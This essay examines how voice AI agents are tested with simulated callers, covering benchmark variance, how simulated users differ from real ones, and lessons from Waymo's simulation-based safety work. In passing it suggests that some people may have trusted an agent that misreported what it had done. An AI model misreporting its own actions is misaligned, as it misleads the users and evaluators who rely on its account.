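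The March scores are out of date. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, runs its own version of the benchmark. On its *Speech to Speech AI Model & Provider Leaderboard*, Phonic 1 leads with 79.9%, followed by GPT-Live-1 with 74.5% and Grok Voice 3.0 with 71.6%. The GPT-Live-1 figure comes from a single trial. These are still pass@1 scores, so they don't show how often an agent would get the same task right several times in a row.

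τ-Voice also shows how noisy a single run can be. OpenAI's agent completed 71% of the 114 retail tasks on a clean line in the main results, but 67.5% over two runs combined, which implies about 64% in the other run. The agent, tasks and conditions were the same.

Two runs, or 228 calls per condition, were enough for Ray and colleagues to show that realistic conditions lowered the retail scores of all three agents. The agents from Google and xAI each fell by 13.2 percentage points, which only just passed the usual test of significance (p = 0.026 and 0.044). The formula for comparing two versions gives 217 calls per condition to detect xAI's fall from 50.0% to 36.8%, close to the 228 used.

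The smaller differences in the study are less reliable. When Ray and colleagues added the conditions one at a time, accents lowered scores by an average of ten points, interruptions and other turn-taking behaviour by seven, and noise by four. xAI's agent lost 18 points to accents and Google's only one. xAI's agent also gained four points when callers began to interrupt it, but this doesn't show that interruptions help, because chance alone could easily move a score by that much over 114 tasks.

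### When more calls add little

All this arithmetic holds only if the calls are independent draws from the calls the agent will really get. The clinic's 840 calls don't meet that condition. They are 40 test cases with 21 calls each, and if the agent can't handle one of the cases, all 21 calls for that case will fail for the same reason.

Statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of calls by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of calls per case and ρ is the share of the variation in results that comes from differences between cases. In the four systems that Bogavelli and colleagues analysed in detail, ρ was between 33% and 47% for task completion. If ρ is 0.4 for the clinic, its 840 calls are equivalent to 840/9, or about 93, independent ones. The margin of error on a 90% success rate is then about six percentage points instead of two. However many times the clinic repeated the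 same 40 cases, the calls would never be equivalent to more than 100 independent ones. Spreading the 840 calls over 120 cases, with seven calls each, would be equivalent to making about 247 independent calls.

EVA-Bench's margins of error fit this pattern. With 1,065 independent calls, a score near 0.5 would have a margin of about 0.03, but the reported margins for the three most accurate systems are between 0.044 and 0.052.

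The seven personas add some variety, so the clinic's calls may be less alike than this calculation assumes. The correction also applies only when the clinic wants to predict how the agent will handle new requests. Repeated calls still help when the clinic compares two versions of the agent on the same 40 cases, or wants to know how dependable the agent is on one case. The clinic can't save effort by borrowing another company's list of hard cases, because Bogavelli and colleagues found that different systems struggle with different scenarios.

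Calls can also resemble one another because they happen at the same time. If the clinic makes 300 calls in an hour on a quiet Sunday, they all use the same versions of the suppliers' models under the same light load. Spreading the calls over a week can vary these conditions at no extra cost.

A large test with the wrong mix of calls gives a precise but wrong estimate of how often the agent succeeds with real callers. If the agent succeeds in 95% of 30 simple cases and 50% of ten harder ones, in which the caller wants to change doctor, the clinic measures a success rate of about 84%. The true rate is 90.5% if one real caller in ten wants to change doctor, and 72.5% if half of them do. Repeating the same cases would only narrow the margin around 84%. The clinic can easily correct this by scoring each type of request separately and weighting the scores by how often the requests appear in its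 phone records. This works only for requests included in the test. If one caller in 20 asks for something that isn't, and the agent always gets it wrong, the agent could handle all 300 test calls correctly and still fail 5% of real callers.

Public benchmarks show how much the choice of tasks might matter. GPT-Realtime-2 at its high reasoning setting completes 39.8% of the tasks in Artificial Analysis' version of τ-Voice. In the company's Speech Agent Arena, where people talk to the agents, the same model succeeds 89.8% of the time. The *Speech Agent Arena Leaderboard* gives a 95% interval of 85.7% to 92.9% for that figure, so chance can't explain the gap. The arena's 15 tasks that use tools are simpler, such as booking a dental check-up or ordering two pizzas and a side for under $45. Its scoring, which is also different, depends on the agent's final tool calls and excludes conversations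 in which the person strayed from the task, according to the company's *Speech to Speech Benchmarking Methodology*. The tasks, the callers and the scoring could all contribute to the 50-point gap.

The ranking of agents can also change from one test to another. Gemini 3.8 Live scores 30.1% on τ-Voice, and its version with extended thinking scores 68.6%. In the arena, the plain version scores slightly higher, at 93.2% against 89.1%. The clinic's calls seem more like the arena's dental check-up than a long telecom dispute, so the clinic might pay for reasoning that its patients would rarely need if it relied on τ-Voice.

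The same benchmark can give different results when different groups run it. Ray and colleagues report 67% for xAI's first reasoning voice model, while Artificial Analysis lists 52.1% for what appears to be the same model. A single run of the 278 tasks has a margin of error of about six points, so the gap probably reflects a difference in set-up.

The rule of three also stops applying if developers fix each failure and rerun the same 300 calls until they all pass, because they have fitted the agent to those calls. The clinic needs some cases that the developers never see. It could write a fresh batch for each major release, run every new case once, and move the ones that fail into the regression set.

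## Whether simulated callers behave like real ones

Every simulated test relies on the assumption that an agent that succeeds with simulated callers will also succeed with people. But real callers may behave differently, for example by giving half the information and hanging up when the agent asks for the rest. They may also rate the agent differently, so that a call the simulated caller liked would have annoyed a real one. Or they may ask for things that none of the test cases contain. Any of these can happen even if the simulated caller always follows its instructions.

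### People and simulators on the same 165 tasks

In March 2026, Zhou, Sun and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University released *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, since revised, which measures how simulated users differ from real ones in behaviour and ratings. The study uses 165 airline and retail tasks from τ-bench, a text benchmark for customer-service agents in which a language model normally plays the customer. The team had 451 people in the United States, and then 31 language models, play the customer in these tasks. The agent was always GPT-5.2. Three separate groups of people covered the tasks, so the team could also measure how much people differ from one another.

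An index from 0 to 100 sums up how closely a simulator resembles people. It is the average of six parts, four of which compare behaviour. For each behaviour, such as using a polite phrase, the score is

100 × 2 × min(M, H) / (M + H)

where M is the model's figure and H is the people's. GPT-4o was polite in 49.0% of its messages and people were polite in 15.3% of theirs, which gives a score of about 48. The fifth part compares the agent's success rates on tasks of similar difficulty, and the sixth compares answers to a survey about the agent. The best simulator was DeepSeek-V3.1.

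| Part of the index | What it compares | People with people | Best simulator with people |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Communication style | Length, politeness and variety of messages | 87.4 | 45.1 |
| Information | How much the customer reveals, and how early | 97.9 | 86.6 |
| Clarification | Doubts, questions and pushback | 88.0 | 74.5 |
| Reaction to errors | Emotion, accusations and changes of approach | 93.5 | 87.6 |
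| Outcomes | The agent's success rate | 91.9 | 88.1 |
| Ratings | Survey answers about the agent | 97.4 | 74.3 |
| Average | | 92.7 | 76.0 |

The widest gap is in style. People sent messages of three words or fewer 29.0% of the time, compared with 1.0% for GPT-4o. In one task, the customer wanted to return an air purifier, and the agent asked for a name, postcode and order number. The person typed "Daiki Johnson 80273" and took eight turns to finish. GPT-4o gave the same details in a full sentence, added that it couldn't remember the order number, and finished in three turns. In another task, the agent opened the wrong airline booking. The person twice replied "Wrong reservation". GPT-4o apologised and told the agent to add the bags to that booking anyway.

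The agent completed 63.6% of the tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulators. It succeeded more often with most of the general-purpose models than with people. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to simulators volunteering information and seldom pushing back, but they didn't test that explanation by varying one behavior at a time. The agent succeeded less often with four models trained specifically to imitate people than it did with people, probably because those models followed the task instructions poorly.

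GPT-5.1 also rated the agent's human-likeness higher than people did by more than half the scale, and its overall performance higher by 18% of the scale. It rated task completion slightly lower than people did. If a clinic asked simulated patients whether they enjoyed a call, their answers would probably be more favorable than those of real patients.

People also disagreed with τ-bench's automatic check of the database, considering the task successful in 70.6% of the conversations that the check marked as failures. Zhou and colleagues treat this as a weakness of the check, and τ-bench does have some faulty tasks. But some of these people may have believed an agent that misreported what it had done.

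Telling a simulator to act more like a person may not help. For 50 of the tasks, Zhou and colleagues gave GPT-5 mini a new prompt that told it to reveal information gradually, push back and show frustration. Polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the 11% for people on those tasks. But expressions of uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, further from the 6% for people, and the index fell from 70.9 to 64.6. *AutoSim* (2026), a study of simulated search users, found that a classifier could still easily tell simulated sessions from real ones after every prompt rewrite, and that only changing the model's weights closed the gap. A clinic therefore can't assume a longer persona description will produce a more realistic patient.

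### Whose behaviour the simulator matches

A simulator can resemble some groups of people more than others. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, January 2026) compared simulated customers with participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. It also used τ-bench, with GPT-4o as the agent.

In the first test, only the model playing the customer changed. On 115 retail tasks, the agent succeeded 67.0% of the time with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9% with Sonnet 4.5. If a testing company switched the model behind its simulated callers, a clinic's score could rise by about nine points even if its agent hadn't improved, and the clinic could wrongly credit its developers.

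To compare the simulated customer with people, the researchers chose 18 tasks at six levels of difficulty, ranging from tasks the agent had failed in all five attempts with the simulated customer to tasks it had completed in all five. Each participant did four tasks by text chat.

The agent succeeded 45.2% of the time with the American participants and 50% with the simulated customer. These averages are close only because larger gaps in opposite directions cancelled out. On the hardest tasks, where the agent never succeeded with the simulated customer, it succeeded 30.8% of the time with people. On tasks where it succeeded 60% of the time with the simulated customer, it succeeded 39.0% of the time with people. The average gap across the six difficulty levels was 15.1 percentage points. Some of the gap at the hardest level is probably due to bad luck in the original five attempts with the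 simulated customer, since an agent with a true success rate of 30% on a task has a 17% chance of failing five times in a row.

The gap varied by group. The table covers participants aged 18 to 34. African American Vernacular English is a variety of English spoken by many Black Americans.

| Group | Agent's success rate (%) | Average gap from simulation (points) |
|---|---:|---:|
| US, Standard American English | 49.2 | 13.0 |
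| US, African American Vernacular English | 41.0 | 18.9 |
| India | 46.2 | 18.9 |
| Nigeria | 43.7 | 17.6 |
| Kenya | 43.5 | 15.6 |

Among Americans of all ages, the gap was 20.3 points for speakers of African American Vernacular English and 11.7 for speakers of Standard American English. The agent's success rate was 39.4% with the first group and 50.6% with the second, and the difference remained after Seshadri and colleagues adjusted for age, education and experience with AI. The two groups differed in race as well as dialect, so the study can't show that dialect alone was responsible. Differences in success rates between countries were not statistically significant.

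A single correction won't work for every group of speakers either. When Seshadri and colleagues told the simulated customer to be less polite, the gap shrank by 4.9 points for speakers of African American Vernacular English but grew by 2.4 points for speakers of Standard American English.

The researchers also read 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with human ones to see who was at fault. They blamed the agent alone in 48.9% of the simulated failures and 24.5% of the human ones. They blamed the customer alone in 40.0% of the simulated failures and 62.2% of the human ones. A developer who saw only simulated failures might do too little to help patients who misunderstand a question.

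Some of those customer errors probably come from the experiment. A participant can misread a task sheet and return the wrong item, but a real customer knows why they got in touch. The same applies to the Carnegie Mellon study, although Zhou and colleagues used an LLM judge to screen out careless role-play. Both studies may therefore understate how well agents perform with real customers.

### Customers with something at stake

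Participants who are paid to return an imaginary air purifier also have little reason to lose interest halfway. Chen (2026), in *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away*, avoided this problem by using 2,790 conversations between an AI sales agent and real customers of a Chinese matchmaking service, 793 of which ended in a payment. Chen gave a language model the real conversation up to a certain point, had it write the customer's next message and compared that message with the real one.

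The simulated messages closely matched those of customers who eventually bought. Among those who didn't buy, real customers resisted the offer in 25.1% of messages and simulated ones in 13.5%, while real customers weighed up the offer in 21.9% and simulated ones in 40.1%. Telling the model that it could be bored or impatient made it too reluctant when it played eventual buyers, and barely changed the difference between buyers and non-buyers. A clinic's patients aren't resisting a sale, but some will say "I'll ring back later" when the agent asks the same question twice, and a simulated patient may be too tolerant to do that.

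Simulators can also be less agreeable than real users. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) applied a similar method to real ChatGPT conversations in which the assistant had disputed or endorsed a user's belief. Real users pushed back in 20.5% of their replies to a challenge and 8.2% of their replies to an endorsement. One GPT simulator pushed back 27.1% of the time in both cases. Claude Sonnet 5.5 distinguished between challenges and endorsements about as strongly as people did, but it pushed back in 50.0% of its replies to a challenge. Of the five simulators tested, only Claude Haiku 4.5 pushed back less than people overall.

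The GPT simulator's replies depended mainly on whether the assistant was right. When the assistant's challenge was mistaken, the simulator pushed back about 49% of the time and real users about 24%. If simulated patients do the same, they will correct factual mistakes by the agent that many real patients would let pass. Huang used language models to label the replies, and the conversations were general chats rather than service calls. Still, the results are a reason not to assume that every simulator is too easy on the agent in the same way.

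### From text to speech

All these studies used typed conversations, so some of the differences may not carry over to phone calls. One of the Carnegie Mellon measures of style counts dashes, which aren't audible in speech, and a person who types "Daiki Johnson 80273" might say something longer aloud. The simulated users' tendency to give every detail at once seems more likely to carry over, because most simulated callers generate their replies as text before converting them to speech.

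Speech also introduces new differences between simulated and real callers. In τ-Voice, for example, Ray and colleagues send the simulated caller the agent's words as text, so it can't mishear them. A real patient on a bad line may hear "Tuesday" as "Thursday" and agree to the wrong day.

Lee, Pyo and colleagues (2026) found in *SpokenUS* that simulators give too much information at once in speech. They gave speech models 100 goals that people had also pursued in recorded conversations. The models tended to give their details in the first few turns, while people spread them over the conversation. Telling one model to give only one or two details per turn made almost no difference. However, the people were talking to other people, while the models were talking to an AI agent, which may account for some of the difference.

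Lee and colleagues then trained their own simulator on spoken conversations with hesitations, corrections and interruptions. It spread out its details much as people did and was much harder for an agent to understand. They measured how accurately an agent built on GPT-4.1 mini recorded what the caller wanted. When the agent had to transcribe the new simulator's speech, its score was 24.3 points lower than when it received the words as text. With an ordinary speech model as the caller, the drop was 3.7 points. A test with fluent callers could therefore miss serious transcription problems, although the study doesn't show how large the drop would be with real people.

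Sounding natural is not good evidence that a simulated caller is realistic, because listeners rated the new simulator higher than recordings of real people for naturalness and similar qualities (4.06 versus 3.67 out of 5).

A simulated caller's settings are also a poor guide to its behavior. In *Prompts versus Rules*, Wang, Khasanova and colleagues (2026) told GPT-4o mini to add "um" and "uh" to its speech, and it put nearly two-thirds of them on the first word of a turn. In 20 calls they examined, τ-Voice's simulated caller interrupted 219 times in 346 agent turns but made a listening sound such as "mm-hmm" only 13 times. The researchers work for Dialpad, a business phone company, and propose their own method for controlling these behaviors. They didn't compare either method with human conversation.

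None of these studies had both people and simulated callers phone the same agent with the same tasks, so they can't show how much simulated calls inflate an agent's success rate.

Hopkins described some of these problems before either comparison with people appeared. In Coval's *From Self-Driving Cars to Voice AI* (2025), she mentions simulated users that are impossibly polite when an agent malfunctions, and others that slip out of character during a long call because language models "really want to be helpful". She also worries about behaviour that nobody thought to simulate, such as when a caller's Italian accent makes an agent reply in a confusing mixture of Spanish and Italian.

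### One failed call becomes a test case

Even a more realistic simulator could only make the requests that someone has written down, so Coval also learns from real calls. According to Norwest, Coval monitors live calls for failures that didn't come up in simulation, people review the difficult ones, and the confirmed failures become new simulated scenarios.

Suppose a patient has an appointment on Wednesday and asks the clinic's agent to "put it back two days". She means Friday, but the agent moves the appointment to Monday and tells her so. She says, "No, that's wrong, can I speak to someone?" The agent transfers her to a receptionist, who books Friday.

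The clinic sends Coval the transcript, the recording and the trace. A metric for detecting confusion or annoyance flags the call. A reviewer listens to it and opens the trace. The transcript has the patient's words right, so speech-to-text did not cause the error. But the tool call contains the 10th instead of the 14th, which means the language model misinterpreted "back". The reviewer marks the call as a failure and adds a note explaining why.

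A developer turns the call into a test case, leaving out the patient's name and date of birth. The simulated patient has an appointment on Wednesday the 12th and asks to put it back two days. If the agent asks which day she means, she says Friday. The agent passes if the test diary shows the appointment on Friday the 14th at the end of the call.

The developer runs the case 20 times on the current agent, which fails 12 times, so the first failure was not a fluke. The developer then changes the prompt so that the agent confirms the new date before it changes the diary, and the agent now passes all 20 times. Because the extra question could disrupt calls that used to go well, the developer also runs the rest of the regression set, then adds the new case to it.

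The clinic should script the patient's opening line, because a simulated caller that improvises might add "to Friday", and then even the old agent would pass. It should also test similar phrases, such as "push it back" and "bring it forward", because otherwise the developer may fix how the agent handles only the one phrase.

### Failures that nobody notices

The patient in this example complained, which made the failure easy to find. If she had been distracted and said "Thanks, bye", the call would have looked like a success.

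Such failures are harder to detect in real calls than in tests, where the clinic knows in advance what the diary should contain. In a real call, the judge has to infer from the conversation what the patient wanted. The caller's satisfaction doesn't prove that the agent handled the call correctly, as Meyer and colleagues found with simulated callers.

Coval recommends choosing calls for human review by warning signs, such as unusual delays, a worsening mood, a confused agent, sensitive subjects and new kinds of request, instead of at random. This finds failures efficiently but gives a poor estimate of how common they are. Suppose the clinic gets 1,000 calls a month and the agent fails in 50. In 20 of those the patient complains, and in the other 30 nobody notices. If the clinic reviews 60 flagged calls, including all 20 complaints, it will conclude that the agent fails 2% of the time, when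 the true rate is 5%. Its new test cases will also all come from failures that patients complained about.

The clinic can correct this by also reviewing a random sample of 100 of the other 940 calls. Reviewers would have about a 96% chance of finding at least one of the 30 hidden failures if they check the diary as well as the transcript. The clinic could also look for patients who phone again within a few days or arrive at the wrong time.

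By the time the clinic notices a failure, a patient has already experienced it. A fault that affects one call in 10,000 would appear about once every ten months at this clinic, but about once a day at a bank that gets 10,000 calls a day. The loop therefore works much faster for large businesses. It is also a poor defence against faults that should never happen, such as reading out another patient's records, so the clinic has to think of those itself and test for them before launch.

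The loop may also miss the people the agent serves worst. If the agent never understands patients with a certain accent, some of them will stop phoning, and there will be no more of their calls to review.

### Comparing versions with an unrealistic caller

Simulated callers can still be useful for comparing two versions of an agent. If they inflate both versions' scores by ten points, the difference between the scores will be correct.

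Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues (2026), in *Screen Before You Serve*, tested this idea at Nubank, a Brazilian digital bank. They used four versions of a text-chat agent for card deliveries, all of which had already served real customers. For each version, an LLM judge scored 1,000 real conversations and 250 simulated ones on the same five criteria.

The simulated customers weren't very realistic. Only 22.4% of them wrote 50 words or fewer in total, compared with 89.0% of real customers. The simulated scores still ranked the best and worst versions correctly, swapping only the two in the middle, and had a correlation of 0.74 with the real scores. A simpler simulator, made by prompting a strong language model, ranked the best version last.

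This is encouraging but weak evidence. With only four versions, a random ranking would put both the best and the worst in the right place one time in 12. Two of the researchers also work for Guardrails AI, which makes the more successful simulator.

Nubank then used simulation to choose which changes to try on real customers. In one live trial, a new agent raised the share of customers who didn't need human help by 4.9 percentage points. In a later trial, a new language model raised it by another 8.8 points. But Nubank didn't try the rejected changes on customers, so the trials can't show whether simulation had picked the best ones.

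The comparison is misleading when the simulated callers' behaviour favours one version. Suppose the clinic's current agent asks for each detail separately and succeeds in 90% of calls. A new version expects patients to give all their details at once, and succeeds 95% of the time when they do and 70% when they don't. If 90% of simulated patients do so, the new version succeeds in 92.5% of simulated calls and looks better. If only 40% of real patients do so, it will succeed in 80% of real calls.

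Chen found this kind of bias in the sales conversations. After a pitch, 75% of simulated customers considered the offer, compared with 45% of real ones. A version of the agent that pitched more often would therefore look more effective in simulation than it really was.

Simulated callers are more dependable for catching regressions. If an update breaks the tool that moves appointments, the agent will fail whether the patient is polite or rude. The clinic can discover this with an unrealistic caller, as long as the caller asks to move an appointment and the test checks the diary.

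For larger changes, Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulators to compare many versions, then having people do a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to check that the ranking stays the same. The clinic could ask ten people to each try ten of its 40 test cases on both versions, for a total of 100 calls per version. It could then expect to detect a fall in the success rate from 90% to 75%, but would probably miss a smaller one. It would also hear how people react when the agent talks over them or asks for a date of birth they have already given.

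## The comparison with self-driving cars

Hopkins founded Coval on an analogy with the cars she used to help test. On the company's launch page at Y Combinator, she writes that AI agents are "facing similar challenges to those in self-driving". When it announced its seed round, Coval called a self-driving car "essentially an agent on wheels", and Norwest sees a "structural similarity" between the two. The argument runs roughly like this:

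1. Voice agents and self-driving cars both sense, decide and act through several models.
2. Both meet more situations than people can test by hand.
3. Simulation made self-driving cars trustworthy.
4. So voice agents need simulation too.

The conclusion can mean either that simulation is a useful test before release because it finds faults or, more strongly, that an agent that passes the test is safe to deploy. Press coverage of the funding round leans towards the stronger claim. The Next Web, for example, writes that businesses need a way to prove their agents work and that "Coval sells that proof."

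Waabi, another developer of self-driving vehicles, similarly says that standard simulators catch bugs and regressions, more advanced ones show where a system will fail, and only the best can provide robust evidence of safety. It calls this last use "the holy grail" and says it depends on showing that the simulator is realistic.

The claim about several models is only partly true, since a speech-to-speech agent uses one model for everything, but the argument doesn't depend on it. The argument depends on the fact that, with both cars and calls, each action changes what happens next, so tests of single parts or single replies miss faults. Testing every situation by hand is also impossible. The claim about what made self-driving cars trustworthy is harder to assess, and the strong conclusion depends on it.

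### Why test drives were not enough

Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety* (2016), a study from the research institute RAND, calculated how far self-driving cars would have to travel to prove themselves against human drivers. In 2013, there were 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles on American roads. If F is the death rate per mile, the chance of driving n miles without a death is (1 − F)^n, the same formula as for a run of calls without a failure. For this chance to fall to 5%:

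n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 0.0000000109) ≈ 275 million miles

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. Google's self-driving project, which later became Waymo, had 55 cars at the time and had driven about 1.3 million miles in six years.

Showing that the cars were better than people would take much longer. The last row of the table is for a case where the cars' true rate is 20% below the human rate, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

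| What the test drives should show | Miles needed, deaths | Miles needed, reported injuries |
|---|---:|---:|
| A rate no higher than the human one, if nothing goes wrong | 275 million | 3.9 million |
| The cars' rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million |
| A rate 20% below the human one | 11 billion | 161 million |

The same hundred cars would need about 500 years to drive 11 billion miles. By then their software would have changed many times, so the early miles would provide little evidence about the current version.

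This arithmetic gave developers a strong reason to turn to simulation. By April 2020, Waymo was simulating about 20 million miles a day, according to its *Off road, but not offline* (2020). At that rate, 11 billion miles take about 18 months. But the RAND formulas apply to real miles, and a simulated mile is evidence about real deaths only if simulated traffic behaves like real traffic. Kalra and Paddock listed simulation as one of several possible supplements to test drives. They also recommended pilot studies, and expected some uncertainty about safety to remain whatever developers did.

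### What Waymo's simulator does

Waymo's engineers pick interesting moments from recorded drives and change them. In a left turn across oncoming traffic, they might make an approaching car speed, distract the driver behind or add a cyclist.

A recorded drive stops being accurate as soon as the car does something different. If the latest software brakes earlier than the car did in the recording, the recorded car behind doesn't react and may pass straight through it. Waymo therefore uses simulated road users that react to the car's new position, and generates what the car's sensors would have detected from there. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) compares simple replay to "stepping into a video replay" and calls it insufficient. Recordings of patients have the same drawback.

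Later tools simulate more of the world. Waymo's *Simulation City* (2021) describes simulating complete trips, such as a 20-minute taxi ride across San Francisco, which can reveal problems that a short clip would miss. The Waymo World Model, which Waymo (2026) announced in February, generates camera images and readings from lidar, a sensor that measures distance with lasers. It builds on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model trained on a large and varied set of videos, so it can create events that Waymo's cars have never recorded, such as a tornado or an elephant on the road. Engineers can also change the weather with a written prompt, or send the car down a route it didn't take.

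Waymo said in August that it had driven "tens of billions" of miles in simulation, though the period this covers is unclear. Its cars had driven 270 million miles without a human driver by the end of June.

A program called the Critic looks for bad driving in both real and simulated miles. According to Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), the Critic, the simulator and the driving software all derive from one underlying model. This is efficient, but the three could share the same errors. If the underlying model is wrong about how cyclists behave, the simulator could create unrealistic cyclists and the Critic might not flag them. A voice test carries a similar risk when closely related language models play the agent, the caller and the judge.

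Some safety researchers worry about this kind of circularity. In Axios' *Robotaxis are learning to drive in an AI-simulated world* (2026), Philip Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University asks, "You have AI talking to AI. Where's the ground truth?" Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road-safety regulator, says that using simulated data both to build and to validate such models will lead to deaths. Waymo responded by pointing to its crash record on real roads, which is a reasonable defence of its cars but relies on real miles rather than simulated ones.

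### How developers check a simulator

*The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026) distinguishes the gap between simulation and reality from the random variation between repeated runs. Running more simulations averages out the random variation but doesn't reduce the gap. To measure the gap, developers have to compare the simulator with something real.

The physical parts of a simulation are the easiest to compare with reality. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (Webb, Smith and colleagues, 2020) describes how Waymo brakes a real car hard on a closed track and checks that the simulated car responds the same way.

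Other drivers are harder to simulate, because the same driver might reasonably do several things. In *Simulation City*, Waymo compares the range of simulated outcomes with the range on real roads. Its example is a car following too closely at a junction. The driver usually brakes in time, but a distracted one may not. As Waymo simulates more variations, the mix of outcomes should approach the real one.

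The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge, a public contest for researchers, uses a similar idea to score simulators. *Bridging Local Observation and Global Simulation in Closed-Loop Traffic Modeling* (2026) explains the method. A simulator receives the start of a recorded scene and continues it 32 times. The scorer then uses those 32 attempts to estimate how probable the real continuation was. As a simplified example, suppose the real driver slowed to about 20 miles an hour. If 8 of the 32 simulated drivers do the same, the estimated probability is 0.25 and the penalty is −ln(0.25), or 1.39. If only one does, the penalty rises to 3.47. The contest combines nine such measures, including speed and acceleration, according to *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026).

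The clinic could adapt this method to its simulated patients. It could cut off 100 real calls halfway, have a simulated patient continue each one 32 times, and count how often the simulated patient does what the real patient did, such as correct the agent or ask for a receptionist. Chen's study of sales conversations made a simpler comparison, using the customer's next message.

Waabi compares how its vehicle drives in matching real and simulated situations. Its founder, Raquel Urtasun, told Axios that the simulator scored 99.7% for realism. Waabi designed the test itself, and other developers don't publish comparable figures. Still, such a comparison is the right kind of evidence for the strong conclusion, because it measures whether the system under test behaves the same way in simulation and in reality. The equivalent for a voice agent would be to have people and simulated callers phone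 it with the same requests.

### What Waymo relied on besides simulation

*Building a credible case for safety*, by Favaro, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, defines a safety case as a formal explanation, with supporting evidence, of why a company considers its system safe enough to deploy. Waymo's safety case includes simulation. For example, *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) describes how Waymo tests candidate software in simulated emergencies before starting driverless service in a new area, measuring collisions and serious injuries. Waymo compares the results with those of a simulated human driver, whose reaction times and braking are based on studies of real people.

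Webb and colleagues describe two ways to estimate how the software would perform without a human driver. Waymo can run the software on recorded drives, which is fast and cheap. Or it can send the car onto public roads with a trained driver at the wheel, and simulate only what would have happened if the driver hadn't taken over. This is slower but more credible, because nearly all the driving is real. Waymo said in 2020 that neither simulation nor real driving alone could support a confident decision.

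Waymo rolled out its self-driving cars slowly. By September 2020, after 11 years of development and more than 15 billion simulated miles, the cars had driven themselves over 20 million miles on public roads. Only 74,000 of those miles, less than 0.4%, were without a human driver ready to intervene.

Waymo still expands in stages. In July 2026, it said it would soon start driverless operations in San Diego, Las Vegas, Tampa and Denver, initially with only its own employees as passengers. In Houston, it began with people on an interest list in February and opened to everyone in August. Waymo (2025) uses twelve criteria to decide when a system is ready because, it argues, no single measure or method can settle the question. In its August 2026 list of lessons, Waymo says there is "no substitute" for miles driven without a human in the car, because they reveal situations that a simulation might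 miss.

The evidence that the cars are safer also comes from real roads. Waymo reports 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers would have had over the 270 million miles, and 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or worse. It reports 841 fewer injury-causing crashes, which implies about 185 for Waymo and about 1,026 for human drivers.

These are the company's own calculations, but an independent study reached a similar conclusion. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, a difference of 68%, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). The study covered about 50 million miles. *IIHS Says Waymo Data Point to Lower Crash Rates in Limited Deployments* (Washington, 2026) reports that the institute considers the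 data promising but narrow. A trade group for insurers wants better figures on the cost and causes of claims.

Deaths are still too rare for a firm comparison. At the human rate in the RAND study, there would be about three deaths in 270 million miles. Even if Waymo's cars had been involved in none, their mileage would be just short of the 275 million miles in RAND's first calculation.

Waymo's history therefore supports the weak conclusion well. Engineers at one of the most successful self-driving companies found testing their code in simulation valuable enough to do on an enormous scale. The history doesn't support the strong conclusion, because Waymo never treated a pass in simulation as sufficient. It also can't show how much of the cars' safety is due to simulation rather than to better sensors, maps, models or supervised driving.

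Hopkins writes that the self-driving industry moved to simulation "using the vast amounts of data we collected". A clinic about to launch its first voice agent may have no recorded calls with an agent, only the 40 test cases its staff wrote.

### How phone calls differ from traffic

A car's speed, its brakes and the state of the road largely determine where it can be in one second, and recorded traffic shows what drivers usually do. A caller can say anything, and the reply depends on how the agent phrased its question. If a car brakes slightly early in a simulation, most of the recorded scene is still useful, but one unexpected question from a voice agent can make the rest of a recorded call useless. The test therefore depends almost entirely on the simulated caller, and simulated customers differ from real ones in how they write, what they reveal and when they object. These differences considerably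 weaken any strong conclusion drawn from the comparison with self-driving cars.

In another respect, phone calls are easier to simulate. Waymo has to simulate the car's brakes and sensors as well as the traffic around it. The clinic needs to simulate only the caller, because it can test the actual agent on the same models and phone line that patients will use. Faults in the agent itself, such as a slow diary lookup or a misread booking code, should therefore appear in tests much as they would in real service. This strengthens the weak conclusion, since these are the faults that a test before release can most reliably find.

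A crash is also easier to recognise than a badly handled call. Crashes leave damage, and US rules require companies like Waymo to report many of them. Researchers can compare the total with crash records for human drivers, although Kalra and Paddock cite an estimate that about a quarter of injuries go unreported. Patients may be satisfied with a failed call, and the clinic probably doesn't know how often its receptionists make similar mistakes. Without a dependable count of real failures, the clinic can't check whether its simulated failure rate was right. This weakens the strong conclusion. It also limits the weak one, because a simulation finds only the faults its judge can detect.

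Waymo tests a specific version of its software and decides when to replace it. The clinic rents its models, and a supplier may update one without warning. Passing a simulated test is therefore weaker evidence of safety for the clinic's voice agent than for a car, but the clinic has more reason than Waymo to keep repeating its simulations.

How much simulation a business needs depends mostly on how much harm a failure could do. Waymo couldn't put untested software on the road because it could injure people. A clinic can let an agent answer a few calls, because a receptionist can usually fix a wrong appointment. Hopkins expects agents to handle work as sensitive as prescribing medication, but a clinic should keep such calls out of an early trial.

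A voice agent's ordinary failures are also common enough to measure in real service. RAND's method for estimating a failure rate to within 20% requires about 96 failures, however rare they are. Recording that many deaths on the road would take 8.8 billion miles of driving. If a voice agent fails in 10% of calls, recording 96 failures would take 960 calls, about a month's worth for a clinic that gets 1,000 calls a month. Car developers' reason for needing simulation therefore doesn't apply to a voice agent's everyday mistakes, although simulation can still spare patients many of them.

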